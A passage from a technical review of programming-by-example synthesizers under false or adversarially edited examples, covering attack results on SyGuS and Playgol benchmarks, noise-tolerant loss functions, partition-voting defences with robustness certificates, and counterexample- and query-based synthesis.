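| Randomly generated, five examples | 30 | 0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On the eight fragile tasks, the synthesizer was always right with the clean examples and always wrong after the chosen edit. To cause this failure, the false output has to be the one that a particular rival program produces. The random controls show that a false output or a large edit is not enough.

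Typos are much weaker because each one can close the gap in loss between the target and the rival by only 1. In the margin-1 example, mistyping "Mary" as "Msry" makes the target wrong on that row. The rival, which returns "Mary Ann", was already wrong there, so the two programs tie at one error each, and the rival still has to win the tie. This may be why typos sometimes worked on the hand-picked tasks but never on the generated ones, where ties seem to have favoured the target.

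The results for margins 1, 2 and 3 mainly confirm that the software agrees with the theory, since Si and Zhang built those tasks to have those margins. The randomly generated tasks are better evidence of how common the problem is. They used varied words and formats, and no single edit broke any of them, in this set or in repeats with other random seeds. Five varied examples were apparently enough to prevent a single edit from making the search choose a rival program.

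These controls measure the danger of a single accidental change, not what an unskilled attacker could do by trying random changes on a private copy until one works. That might not take long on the hand-picked tasks, where random changes succeeded in more than a tenth of trials overall. But on the generated tasks with margin 1, typos failed in all 6,000 trials.

### Public benchmark tasks

For tasks written by others, Si and Zhang used SyGuS-Comp, a competition in syntax-guided synthesis that added a separate PBE track in 2016. One task in that year's report, *SyGuS-Comp 2016* (2016), is to write a program that turns a person's name into initials. The grammar includes the constants the program needs, such as the space and the full stop.

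By the following year the track had 108 string tasks. Alur, Fisman and colleagues (2017) report in *SyGuS-Comp 2017* that the best of three solvers solved 89 of them. Many of the tasks come with far more examples than a spreadsheet user would type. *Program Synthesis using Abstraction Refinement* (2017) reports between 4 and 400 examples per task, with a median of 14.

Si and Zhang gave their synthesizer three, four or five examples from each task and held one back as a test. They kept only the tasks that the synthesizer solved with clean examples, which left 79, 69 and 66 tasks respectively. For recognized families of tasks, such as names and phone numbers, they also tested the returned program on a wider set of inputs.

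| Examples given | Outputs changed | Tasks broken |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 of 79 |
| 3 | 2 | 79 of 79 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 of 69 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 of 66 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 of 66 |
| 5 | 3 | 66 of 66 |

The jumps from almost none to all come when the adversary has rewritten a majority of the rows. An adversary who controls two rows out of three can pick almost any program that disagrees with the target on both and copy its outputs. That program then gets at most one row wrong, while the target gets two wrong. The same is true of three rows out of five. Such attacks take very little searching to find. Si and Zhang tried only two replacements per row at these budgets, which gives 18 ways to alter one or two rows out of three, and this was enough to break all 79 tasks.

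The 100% figures are therefore nearly inevitable and provide little information about these tasks or this synthesizer. They match the ambiguity bound, under which a specification with three examples can tolerate at most one false output, and one with five can tolerate at most two.

The low figures are more informative. A specification with three rows can have a margin of at most 3, and it needs that full margin to guarantee that it survives one edit. In 78 of the 79 tasks, the search found no rival close enough to win. Most of these specifications therefore seem to be about as robust as three rows can be. This is probably because real formatting tasks tend to change every row in a distinctive way, so that a program that extracts the wrong part of a phone number, for example, usually gets every phone number wrong.

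The one exception is a task to remove a country name from the end of a text. After a single edit, the synthesizer produced a program that returns the first word instead. Suppose two of the three example inputs are "Lima Peru" and "Oslo Norway", for which both the correct program and this one return the city. Only a third input such as "New York USA" would distinguish the programs, and the adversary could change its output from "New York" to "New". In the actual task, the synthesized program failed on the held-out example and was right on 6 of 18 further inputs.

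Si and Zhang's language originally had no operation for removing country names, so the synthesizer could not solve this task until they added one. The addition raised coverage to all 79 tasks and led to the only success for an attacker allowed one edit. Without it, the task would not have appeared in the attack results. A synthesizer that solves more tasks has more tasks on which an adversary can make it fail, so attack rates from before and after a change to the language are not directly comparable.

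The results also depend on the size of the candidate pool. On the country task, the search found the attack with 100 replacements but missed it with 20. This makes the most reassuring result in the table, 0 of 66 for two edits among five rows, less conclusive, because that search used only two replacements per row. It could build only 50 altered specifications per task, compared with about 100,000 for 100 replacements per row. A larger search might find some attacks. It would find none on a task whose margin over every rival is 5, but nobody has shown that all 66 tasks have such a margin.

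The 108 tasks from 2017 also cover only 27 scenarios, each in four sizes (*CLX*, 2018, appendix). If Si and Zhang's selection includes several sizes of the same scenario, cutting each task down to three examples could leave near-duplicates. Their 95% confidence interval for the single-edit attack, 0.2% to 6.8%, treats the 79 tasks as independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

### Changed inputs, deleted rows and added rows

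Si and Zhang also let the adversary alter inputs, delete examples or inject new ones. Each was less damaging than changing outputs. With three examples given, the results were:

| Adversary's move | Rows affected | Tasks broken |
|---|---|---|
| Change outputs | 2 | 79 of 79 |
| Change inputs | 2 | 21 of 79 |
| Change inputs | 3 | 69 of 79 |
| Delete examples | 2 | 1 of 79 |
| Inject examples | 2 | 1 of 79 |

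Changing an input is harder because the output next to it stays the same. The adversary has to find a new input for which the rival program produces that output and the target does not. Sometimes this is easy. If the target returns the first word and the rival returns the second, the adversary can change "Ada Lovelace → Ada" to "Lovelace Ada → Ada". It is impossible if the target returns the text before the first space, the rival returns the text before the last space, and the output is "John". Any input for which the rival returns "John" contains only one space, so the target returns "John" too. This kind of obstacle would explain how ten tasks survived even when the adversary could change all three inputs.

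Deletions and injections are weak for a simpler reason, which the losses again show:

| Move | Target's loss | Rival's loss | Gap closes by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a separating row the rival's output | Rises by 1 | Falls by 1 | 2 |
| Delete a separating row | No change | Falls by 1 | 1 |
| Inject a row with an output that only the rival produces | Rises by 1 | No change | 1 |

Two deletions or two injections narrow the gap by 2, the same as one changed output. Each of the three attacks broke exactly one of the 79 tasks, presumably the same one each time because no other task had a small enough gap.

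Deletion is also a weak attack because the target program still fits every remaining row. A rival program can at best tie with it on fit, and the synthesizer must then break the tie in the rival's favor. The same is true when a user carelessly leaves out an unusual row, since this has the same effect as deleting it.

It is still surprising that the synthesizer found the right program for 78 of 79 tasks after losing two of its three examples. One example normally fits many programs, so either the remaining example ruled out all the wrong programs the synthesizer would have preferred, or few existed. Si and Zhang had developed the language on these benchmark files, and in a small language built around a set of tasks, few programs fit the same example. A synthesizer that writes Python would have many more programs to choose from after the same deletions.

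### Playgol and the limits of the language

The second public test comes from outside the competition. In *Playgol*, Cropper (2019) built a system that learns reusable programs by setting itself practice tasks, and tested it partly on 94 text transformations from real-world data. The name Playgol now also refers to the data. Si and Zhang used a later version with 325 tasks, from *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction* (Lee, Koo and colleagues, 2025). One task turns "Conger, Minnesota(MN)" into "State: Minnesota". Each task has five examples, and Si and Zhang gave the synthesizer three and held back two.

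Lee and colleagues mention correcting some mislabelled tasks in the data by hand. So false examples occur in a published benchmark even without an adversary, though these mistakes may not match what a rival program would output.

Lee and colleagues also used the data, but gave their own system only one example per task because, they argued, users often provide very little. The system has a language model write candidate programs, discards any that fail the example, and uses a language model again to choose among the rest by comparing their outputs on the other inputs. With one example, the margin over any rival is at most 1, so a single false output eliminates the target before the second step begins and leaves only wrong programs to choose from.

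Si and Zhang's synthesizer solved 141 of the 325 Playgol tasks with clean examples. Chosen edits to the outputs broke 8 of the 141 (5.7%). Typos broke a task in 7 of 705 trials (about 1%), and random outputs from the candidate pool did so in 5 of 705 (about 0.7%). The difference between chosen edits and typos was 4.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 8.2, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

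However, 705 trials on 141 tasks is only five per task. The seven successful typos broke between two and seven different tasks, so an attacker who made five random typos in each specification might have broken nearly as many tasks as the search did. The comparison shows that a chosen edit is more dangerous than a single random typo, but it is weaker evidence that finding a damaging edit takes skill.

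These rates exclude the other 184 tasks. For 180 of them, the synthesizer found no program that fitted the clean examples, and for 4 it found one that failed on the held-out inputs. Many of the excluded tasks need operations that the language lacks, such as deleting part of a text, looking something up in a table, or working on individual characters. Coverage of new SyGuS tasks was lower still. After Si and Zhang fixed the language, the synthesizer solved 6 of the next 30 files, and two edits broke all 6.

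The missing tasks may not break at the same rate. Extending the language to cover them would add new rivals for every task, including the 141 it already covers. The smallest margin over any rival could then only stay the same or fall, since the old rivals would remain.

If-statements reduce this margin to 1 for practically every specification, because adding a single exception to the target creates a rival, such as one that returns "Mary Ann" for "Mary Ann Evans". If the adversary makes that one edit, the rival fits all the examples, and a synthesizer that minimizes loss first will choose it over the target. This is mostly harmless, because the program gets only that name wrong. But the margin no longer distinguishes such a rival from one that would get the whole column wrong. For rich languages, a synthesizer has to weigh the number of errors against the complexity of the program, instead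 of using complexity only to break ties.

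## Noise-tolerant objectives and voting as defences

Researchers designed most defences against false examples for accidental errors such as typos. Some of these methods accept a program that gets a few rows wrong, and others synthesize several programs from different rows and take a vote. Both can withstand some adversarial edits. But when only one row separates the target program from a rival, they recover the target by ignoring that row, so they return the wrong program to an honest user who wanted the rival.

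### Training on typos

In one illustration from Devlin and colleagues, a user who wants surnames first types "Smith, Jhn" for "john Smith" and "LEe, Frank" for "Frank Lee (123)". No sensible program produces these outputs, so a synthesizer that must fit every row cannot return the intended program.

To make RobustFill tolerate such mistakes, they added random typos to its training examples. From the network's candidate programs, the system then chose the one whose outputs had the lowest character edit rate relative to the given outputs, rather than requiring an exact match. They also dropped a pruning step that had improved RobustFill's accuracy on clean examples. That step discards a partial program as soon as its output differs from the given one, so a single typo could eliminate the correct program.

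Devlin and colleagues tested this version of RobustFill on the 205 spreadsheet tasks, with four examples each, by inserting, deleting or substituting random characters in the inputs and outputs. Its accuracy fell by about two percentage points for each wrong character. Excel's FlashFill solved 92% of the tasks with clean examples, but one or two wrong characters left it "effectively broken". In the noisy comparison they highlight, RobustFill scored 80% and FlashFill 6%. Training on typos did not reduce RobustFill's accuracy on clean examples.

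Devlin and colleagues attribute the tolerance for typos to the network, which works with probabilities and continuous values. But the two systems also differed in their rule for accepting a program, and the experiment did not test the two changes separately. *Inductive Program Synthesis over Noisy Data* (Handa and Rinard, 2020) showed that a symbolic search can also tolerate typos if it has a looser rule.

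### Matching the loss to the noise

Handa and Rinard's synthesizer considers every program up to a size limit. It groups together programs that give the same outputs on the example inputs, since these must have the same loss, and finds the simplest program in each group. It then returns the one with the best combination of loss and complexity. The designer can choose how to combine them:

- Minimize the loss, and use complexity only to break ties. Si and Zhang's synthesizer does this.
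- Minimize loss + λ × complexity, where λ sets the price of a more complex program.
- Return the simplest program that gets at most k examples wrong.

The weighted sum penalizes the exceptions that if-statements allow. If λ is 0.3 and "unless the input is Mary Ann Evans" adds four units of complexity, the added complexity raises the sum by 1.2, while removing one error lowers it by only 1, so the synthesizer leaves the exception out.

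The loss function also matters a great deal. Handa and Rinard took 16 string tasks from the SyGuS competition, with four to seven examples each, and deleted one character from most or all of the outputs. They measured how many outputs had to stay correct for the synthesizer to find a program that fit all the original examples.

| Loss function | How it scores a row | Correct outputs needed |
|---|---|---|
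| One deletion | 0 for a match, 1 if deleting one character explains the difference, otherwise infinite | None on all 16 tasks |
| Edit distance | The number of single-character edits needed | None on 8 tasks, two on 7, three on 1 |
| 0/1 | 0 for a match, 1 for any mismatch | One to four |

With the 0/1 loss, a surname-extraction task needed all four of its outputs to be correct. This loss treats "Jhn" as no more informative than a random word, while the other two losses use the letters that remain.

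Handa and Rinard also tested the synthesizer on phone-number tasks with 400 examples each, replacing random digits in the outputs. Even when about 54% of the digits were wrong, it always found a program that reproduced the original outputs. Neither test used held-out inputs, so a program that fits all the original examples but is wrong on other inputs would also count as a success.

In 2021 Handa and Rinard explained why a matching loss function works so well. They describe a noise source by the probability ρ(y | z) that correct outputs z turn into the received outputs y. The synthesizer has the best chance of being right if it chooses the z that minimizes

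−log ρ(y | z) − log π(z)

where π(z) is the combined prior probability of all the programs that produce z. The first term is the optimal loss function for that noise source.

Suppose the noise leaves 90% of outputs intact and deletes one random character from the rest. The synthesizer receives "Mary Ann Evans → Mry". If the user wants the text before the first space, the correct output is "Mary", which becomes "Mry" with probability 0.1 × 1/4 = 0.025, for a loss of 3.69. If the user wants the text before the last space, the correct output is "Mary Ann", which can't become "Mry" by losing one character, so the loss is infinite. The misspelled row is still enough to identify the right program, although the 0/1 loss counts it as an error for both programs.

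Handa and Rinard prove that, for a finite set of programs, success becomes almost certain as examples accumulate if two conditions hold. The inputs must eventually distinguish every pair of programs that behave differently, and the noise must leave enough information that only outputs close to the true ones can score nearly as well as the true ones.

The noise condition fails in a simple case where one program adds "a" to the start of its input, another adds "b", and the noise always deletes the first character of the output. Both programs then appear to turn "cat" into "cat", so no number of examples can distinguish them. The synthesizer's probabilities of success for a user who wants "a" and for one who wants "b" add up to at most 1, so a higher probability for one limits the probability for the other.

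The loss function can also make convergence impossible. If it allows only for substituted characters, it gives an infinite penalty to any program whose output differs in length from the one in the noisy example. Noise that deletes characters will then eliminate the correct program.

### Chosen edits are not random noise

A convergence guarantee describes average performance, so it does not rule out the exceptions an adversary would look for. It also applies only with enough examples, and a user who types three or five may provide far too few.

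A loss function tuned to random noise can even make a chosen edit more effective. Consider three clean rows that separate the first-space program from the last-space program:

| Input | Text before the first space | Text before the last space | Edits between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary Ann Evans | Mary | Mary Ann | 4 |
| Edgar Allan Poe | Edgar | Edgar Allan | 6 |
| Johann Wolfgang von Goethe | Johann | Johann Wolfgang von | 13 |

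The user wants the text before the first space, and the adversary changes one output from "Johann" to "Johann Wolfgang von". Under 0/1 loss, the target has one error and the rival has two, so the synthesizer still returns the target. Under edit distance, the target's loss is 13 and the rival's is 4 + 6 = 10, so the synthesizer returns the rival. Under the one-deletion loss, that row gives the target an infinite loss, because no deletion can turn "Johann" into a longer text.

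The 0/1 loss protects the target because the margin is more than twice the number of altered rows. The loss only counts mismatched rows, so this protection holds however the false outputs arose. It uses less of the information in an output with a typo, but an adversary gains nothing extra by choosing a row with a long output. RobustFill also chooses programs by counting character edits, and Devlin and colleagues tested it only on random edits.

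Handa and Rinard briefly considered noise that resembles "a valid but incorrect computation" and expected their method to need a balance of correct outputs in that case. An adversary who copies a rival's outputs produces this kind of noise.

### Voting across groups of examples

Si and Zhang propose a defence called version-space partition aggregation (VPA), which limits how much of the decision any one row can affect:

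1. Divide the examples into groups that do not overlap.
2. Run the synthesizer separately on each group.
3. Run the resulting programs on a shared set of inputs, and count programs that give the same outputs as votes for the same behaviour.
4. Return the simplest program from the largest set of matching programs.

Suppose a user who wants the text before the first space gives five examples, and the adversary changes the output for Mary Ann Evans from "Mary" to "Mary Ann". The synthesizer prefers the first-space program whenever both fit:

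| Group | Examples received | Program | Output for Edgar Allan Poe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ada Lovelace → Ada, Grace Hopper → Grace | Before the first space | Edgar |
| B | Mary Ann Evans → Mary Ann, Alan Turing → Alan | Before the last space | Edgar Allan |
| C | Jane Austen → Jane | Before the first space | Edgar |

The first-space program wins by two votes to one. If the synthesizer had used all five rows at once, it would have returned the last-space program, which fits every row.

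VPA compares programs by behaviour because the same program can be written in many ways. If group A had returned "the first word" and group C "everything before the first space", a vote on program text would have been a three-way tie. *SMSR* (2026), a study of language-model agents with poisoned memories, found a similar problem with voting on text. Honest answers varied in wording, so the vote for them was split, while the poisoned answers repeated the same claim. Attacks succeeded 93.3% of the time when the system compared answers as text, and 37.8% over a longer series of runs when it compared their verdicts.

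The idea comes from defences against poisoned training data. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides a training set into many parts, trains a classifier on each, and returns the most common prediction. Each item's part depends only on the item itself, so inserting or deleting one affects a single classifier. Altering an item counts as two changes, because the item may move to another part. For at least half the test images of handwritten digits, the method guarantees the same prediction despite more than 500 inserted or deleted training images. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of photographs, the guarantee covers only nine such changes.

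### The certificate

VPA's guarantee depends on how far ahead the winner is. If the leading behaviour has v₁ votes and the runner-up has v₂, then no change to

ρ = ⌊(v₁ − v₂ − 1) / 2⌋

or fewer of the groups' programs can change the winner. Each change can take a vote from the leader and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two, and at least one vote of the lead must remain.

| Groups | Leader | Runner-up | Changes the vote is certain to withstand |
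|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) uses the same condition, a lead of at least 2k + 1 votes, for models that generate text.

VPA can translate changes in programs into changes in rows only if each altered row affects a single group. This condition fails if the synthesizer processes the whole specification before dividing the rows, for example to collect constants that its programs may use. One false output could then add a misleading constant to every group's search. Si and Zhang avoid this by collecting constants in advance from the clean examples, which a deployed system would not have. They acknowledge that this favours the defence.

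Even a large certificate shows only that the clean examples would have produced the same winner, not that the winner is correct. If all three groups contain only two-word names, they may vote unanimously for the wrong program. The shared inputs must also distinguish the candidates. If these inputs are all two-word names, VPA counts first-space and last-space programs as identical and returns the simpler one.

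Dividing the examples also leaves less information in each group. If a synthesizer needs n examples to find the right program, N examples provide at most ⌊N/n⌋ useful groups, and withstanding k altered examples takes 2k + 1 unanimous groups. Five examples can guarantee protection against two alterations if one example is enough to identify the program. If it takes two, five examples provide only two useful groups and no guarantee, so protection against one alteration needs six examples.

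In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples, any defence can tolerate at most a constant multiple of N/n poisoned examples in a training set of size N. They prove this for several kinds of classification problem. If the conjecture holds, partition voting with the most efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. But constant factors matter a great deal when there are only a handful of examples, so the conjecture is little help in determining whether the limit for a spreadsheet user is one false row or two.

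### What voting adds in practice

Si and Zhang tested VPA against an adaptive attack, in which the adversary knows the groups and the shared inputs and searches for the edits that most damage VPA itself. They also ran a version in which the groups were random and hidden from the adversary.

| Tasks | Examples | Outputs changed | No defence | VPA, groups known | VPA, groups hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
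| Generated, margin 1 | 5 | 1 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Generated, margin 2 | 6 | 2 | 0% | 0% | 12.5% |
| SyGuS | 3 | 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

VPA recovered the target on all 30 generated tasks with margin 1. The average lead in these votes was exactly 1, so the certificate was 0 and did not guarantee the result. This happens in the example above, where the group with the false row votes for the rival and the other two vote for the target.

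With margin 2, the adversary can alter both separating rows and control two of the three groups. Hiding the groups helped in one-eighth of cases. Si and Zhang averaged over eight random groupings, so perhaps one grouping put both separating rows in the same group, where they could affect only one vote.

On SyGuS, VPA failed on all 79 tasks. Each of a task's three examples was its own group, so two false examples gave the adversary a majority, and shuffling the examples could not change that. The ambiguity bound implies that no other method could have protected every target.

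Voting did not help in the other SyGuS tests either. VPA's accuracy was the same as the undefended synthesizer's with one false output among three, and with two or three among five. These attacks targeted the undefended synthesizer, so a search aimed at VPA might have lowered its accuracy further.

Si and Zhang report that VPA recovered the correct behaviour on 129 of the 141 Playgol tasks. Without any defence, the attack succeeded on only 8 of them, leaving 133 unharmed. The two counts come from slightly different checks, so the gap of four tasks may mean little, but there is no sign of an improvement. On the randomly generated tasks, where attacks on the undefended synthesizer always failed, VPA's accuracy was 97.5%. Some loss is expected when each program comes from fewer examples.

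These comparisons use a synthesizer that already minimizes the number of mismatched rows. VPA might help a strict synthesizer more, or a learned one that a single strange output can mislead, because that output would affect only one group. Si and Zhang did not test VPA with a learned synthesizer. A learned synthesizer may also receive fewer examples per group than it was trained on, which hurt the Karel models that had always trained on five.

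### Recovery at margin 1

VPA's full recovery on the margin-1 tasks depends on which program the synthesizer ranks higher. Si and Zhang compared several defences on two versions of a small constructed problem, one whose costs favour the target and one whose costs favour the rival.

| Method | Costs favour the target | Costs favour the rival | SyGuS, one false output among three |
|---|---|---|---|
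| Minimize mismatched rows | 0% | 0% | 98.7% |
| Trimmed loss | 100% | 0% | 98.7% |
| Simplest program with at most k wrong | 100% | 0% | 98.7% |
| VPA | 100% | 0% | 98.7% |
| Edit distance | 0% | 0% | 94.9% |
| Leave-one-out voting | 0% | 0% | 12.7% |

At margin 1, only one row separates the target from the rival, and trimmed loss, the at-most-k rule with k = 1, and VPA all in effect ignore it. Trimmed loss leaves the worst-fitting rows out of the total. If it drops one row, both programs fit the remaining rows, and the lower-cost program wins. The at-most-k rule accepts both programs and returns the lower-cost one. VPA reaches the same result because its groups without the separating row choose by cost.

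Leave-one-out voting synthesizes a program from each subset that omits one example. With three examples, each example appears in two of the three subsets, so one false output can influence a majority of the votes. This probably explains much of the method's low score on SyGuS, although Si and Zhang attribute the score to the small number of examples in each subset.

Ignoring the separating row has a price. In the five-name example above, a user who wants the text before the last space would honestly type "Mary Ann" for Mary Ann Evans and the same first names for everyone else. Those rows are identical to the ones that the adversary created:

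| Program returned | User wanted the first space, one output altered | User wanted the last space, nothing altered |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first space | Right | Wrong |
| Before the last space | Wrong | Right |

The same is true of Si and Zhang's margin-1 constructions, where the altered examples are exactly what an honest user who wanted the rival program would supply. VPA returned the target on all 30 of these tasks. Because VPA is deterministic, it would also wrongly return the target to 30 honest users who wanted the rival, given the same examples and the same list of possible programs. Si and Zhang do not report this reversed test.

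The at-most-k rule can fail honest users even when all their examples are correct. For the specification "Ada Lovelace → Ada, Grace Hopper → Grace", a program that always outputs "Ada" is wrong on only one row. With k = 1, a synthesizer that ranks constants as simplest would choose that program and fill the whole column with "Ada".

Whether recovery helps more users than it harms depends on how common attacks are. Suppose that 9,000 of 10,000 users want the first-space program and 1,000 want the last-space program, that each user gives only one row that distinguishes the two programs, and that an adversary alters that row for 1% of users. The synthesizer then receives "Mary Ann" from 90 users whose rows were altered and 990 whose rows were not. Returning the first-space program would help the 90 and fail the 990. Given these probabilities, Handa and Rinard's formula would choose the last-space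 program. Recovery would help more users than it harmed only if attacks were much more common or almost nobody wanted the last-space program.

Instead of recovery, Si and Zhang suggest using VPA to flag a specification as ambiguous when the vote is close, so that the user can supply another example. The certificate was 0 for nearly all the SyGuS tasks in the adaptive test, so a system that withheld its answer whenever the certificate was 0 would have avoided nearly all of those errors. It might also have withheld answers from many honest users, because the lead on these tasks is, according to Si and Zhang, close to one vote even with clean examples.

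## Counterexamples and queries to the user

Another example can help resolve an ambiguous specification only if it rules out a wrong program that fits the existing examples. An adversary would leave out inputs that expose wrong programs, so a synthesizer can undo the harm if it can find those inputs and learn the correct outputs.

### Propose, check, repeat

In counterexample-guided synthesis, a synthesizer proposes a program that fits the examples so far, and a checker looks for a counterexample, an input on which the program is wrong. If it finds one, the system adds the input and its correct output to the specification, and the synthesizer tries again. Chan and Cotterell list a 2008 thesis by Armando Solar-Lezama among the early works on the method.

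Suppose the user wants the text before the first space and starts with one example:

| Round | Newest example | Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada Lovelace → Ada | Always "Ada" | Grace Hopper |
| 2 | Grace Hopper → Grace | Text before the last space | Mary Ann Evans |
| 3 | Mary Ann Evans → Mary | First unbroken run of letters | Jean-Luc Picard |
| 4 | Jean-Luc Picard → Jean-Luc | Text before the first space | None |

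Each counterexample rules out at least the latest proposed program, so in a language of N programs the loop ends after at most N rounds. This assumes that the synthesizer always finds a program that fits the examples if there is one, and that the checker never misses an error.

The checker also needs its own source of correct outputs. For a spreadsheet, that is usually the user, who notices a wrong output and corrects it. A user who applies the program to thousands of rows without checking the results will supply no counterexamples.

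*CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis* (Polgreen, Abboud and Kroening, 2020) uses a neural network as the synthesizer in this loop to find loop invariants. These are conditions that hold when a program loop starts, stay true after every pass, and rule out some error. Suppose x starts at 0, grows by 2 on each pass, and must never equal 7. Then "x is even" is an invariant, but "x is not 7" isn't, because it holds when x is 5 and fails one pass later. These requirements form a logical formula, so an automatic solver can check a proposed invariant against every possible input.

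The network resembles RobustFill's and was trained on about 29 million random programs. It solved 12 benchmark problems when given a single set of examples and 21 when the loop added counterexamples. A standard symbolic version of the loop solved 23, a more elaborate one solved 26, and the solver CVC4 solved 53.

With a neural network as the synthesizer, the loop may also run forever. Unlike a symbolic synthesizer, the network can repeat a proposal that a counterexample has refuted, because when none of its candidates fits every example, the system sends the checker the one that fits the most examples. Any program the loop does return is still provably correct.

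Counterexamples can also differ from the network's training data. To keep the two similar, Polgreen and colleagues had the solver randomize its choices in the same way for both. The synthesis loop can also produce false examples. When a proposed invariant holds before a pass through the program's loop and fails after it, the system cannot always determine which of the two outputs is wrong. It changes the first, sometimes mistakenly, and discards older counterexamples to limit the effect of these mistakes.

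### Reconstructing a black box

Someone trying to copy a hidden program has no formula to check proposals against, but can run the program and compare outputs. Hajipour, Malinowski and Fritz (2020), in *IReEn*, did this for Karel, using the synthesizer of Bunel and colleagues:

1. Run the hidden program on 50 random grids.
2. Give five of the resulting examples to the synthesizer, which writes a list of candidate programs.
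3. Score the candidates on all 50 examples and note the best one.
4. Choose five new examples from those that the best candidate got wrong, and return to step 2.

After ten rounds, the system returns the best candidate from any round. The table shows how often that program was correct on 100 further grids.

| Examples | One candidate per round | 50 candidates per round |
|---|---|---|
| Random, single round | 49.36% | 63.72% |
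| Random, single round, network fine-tuned on random grids | 55.64% | 70.12% |
| Random, ten rounds | 61.64% | 73.24% |
| Random, ten rounds, fine-tuned network | 65.55% | 78.08% |
| Crafted | 55.04% | 68.72% |

The crafted examples come from the standard Karel dataset, whose generator has access to the program and ensures that the examples exercise its branches. The loop outperformed them without that access, though it had 50 examples to draw on and the crafted sets contain five. With 50 candidates, fine-tuning and ten rounds together helped most with programs whose only control structure was a while loop, raising accuracy from 61.58% to 93.33%. For programs combining several loops or conditionals, accuracy rose from 27.12% to 56.22%.

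IReEn collects all its examples before the first proposal, so it can find counterexamples only among those 50 grids. If none of them triggers a particular branch, the examples provide no evidence of what that branch does. The usual Karel test, which uses one held-out grid, is lenient. With crafted examples and one candidate, 73.12% of programs passed it, but only 55.04% passed the test with 100 held-out grids.

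### Choosing the question

A synthesizer can also look for ambiguity on its own by comparing its candidate programs. If they give different outputs for some input, it can ask the user for the correct output, and any answer will eliminate at least one candidate.

Take the four programs that fit the Ada and Grace examples: text before the first space, text before the last space, first run of letters, and "Ada" or "Grace" depending on the first letter. Some questions separate them better than others:

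| Question | Outputs of the four programs | Eliminated in the worst case | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing | Alan, Alan, Alan, Ada | 1 | 0.81 bits |
| Mary Ann Evans | Mary, Mary Ann, Mary, Grace | 2 | 1.5 bits |
| Jean-Claude Van Damme | Jean-Claude, Jean-Claude Van, Jean, Grace | 3 | 2 bits |

Lee and colleagues choose the question that eliminates the most candidates in the worst case. Chan and Cotterell choose the one with the most expected information,

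H(x) = −Σ p(y | x) log₂ p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the combined probability of the remaining programs that output y for the input x. The table treats the four programs as equally likely, and both rules pick Jean-Claude Van Damme.

Lee and colleagues' system sends its questions to a language model instead of the user. They tested it on 119 Playgol tasks that had both correct and incorrect candidate programs. Randomly choosing a candidate that fit the examples got every output right on 66.6% of tasks. Asking questions raised this to 93.3%, with little more than one question per task.

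The quality of the answers mattered more on a set of Python tasks. Choosing at random solved 70.6% of them. The system solved 85.9% when GPT-4.1 answered its questions, but 73.2% when the weaker GPT-4o mini did. It asked almost the same number of questions in both cases, so wrong answers had cancelled most of the benefit.

Karel has far too many possible grids to compare candidate programs on all of them. *Neural Program Synthesis with Query* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) instead trains a network to generate informative grids. The network receives the examples so far and produces the next input, and the hidden program supplies the output.

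To train it, they represented each program as a point p and each set of examples as a probability distribution over the same space, with mean μ and spread σ. The training loss is

−log [ N(p\*; μ, σ) / Σᵢ N(pᵢ; μ, σ) ]

where N is the normal density, p\* is the true program, and the sum runs over all the programs in a training batch. The loss is low when the examples make the true program much more likely than the others.

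They then trained separate synthesizers on random, crafted and queried examples, with five examples per program. With one of the two synthesizer designs they tried, the returned program was correct on those five grids and 95 others in 32.28% of cases for random examples, 47.60% for crafted ones and 48.48% for queried ones. Each synthesizer had trained on its own kind of examples, so the queried grids' advantage over random ones came from the extra information they gave about the program, not from unfamiliar inputs.

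The results for integer lists were less impressive. For four-statement programs, queried examples gave 68.20%, compared with 52.03% for random and 80.26% for crafted ones. That search stopped at the first program that fit the examples, and the queried examples probably left more wrong programs that it could find before the target. When the search continued until it reached the target, queried and crafted examples did equally well, but in real use a search has no target program to check against.

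### Hidden Python functions

*CodeARC* lets language models make queries and receive counterexamples. The benchmark has 1,114 hidden Python functions, each with 10 initial examples. A model can run the function on inputs of its choice until it has 30 examples in total. It can also submit a program to an automatic tester, which searches for inputs where the program's output differs from the hidden function's. The model gets two tests, and the last one decides whether it has succeeded, so it can use at most one counterexample.

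The best of 18 models, OpenAI's o3-mini, solved 52.7% of the problems when the functions had no meaningful names, and 59.5% when it could see names such as "is_palindrome". *CodeARC* also reports what happened to o3-mini's first program for each problem, combining both versions of the benchmark:

| First program | Share of problems |
|---|---|
| Fails at least one of the 10 initial examples | 32.4% |
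| Fits all 10, but the tester finds an error | 28.7% |
| Fits all 10, and the tester finds no error | 38.9% |

More than two in five of the programs that fit the examples were wrong. The true share may be higher because the tester can miss errors.

*CodeARC* attributes these failures to examples that don't fully specify the function. However, examples alone never single out one Python program, so success also depends on which functions the model assigns high probability. Showing o3-mini the function's name, without adding examples, raised its score by seven points.

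Across both versions, o3-mini's final success rate was 56.1%, so a second attempt after seeing a counterexample apparently added about 17 points. The model's own questions helped less, since it still solved 51.3% with only the initial ten examples.

The tester can be stricter than a user. One hidden function checks whether all the items in a list are different. The model's first version fit the examples, but the tester found a list that crashes the hidden function but not the model's version, so the model had to reproduce the crash to pass.

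These scores are now mainly of historical interest. The *CodeARC* leaderboard still has no results for frontier models newer than o3-mini. Chan and Cotterell published new results in November 2026, but only for open models with up to 32 billion parameters, the best of which solved 41.5%. A related test suggests that current systems can do much better. In July 2026, an agent that tries to falsify its hypotheses about a game's rules scored 100% on the public demo games of ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

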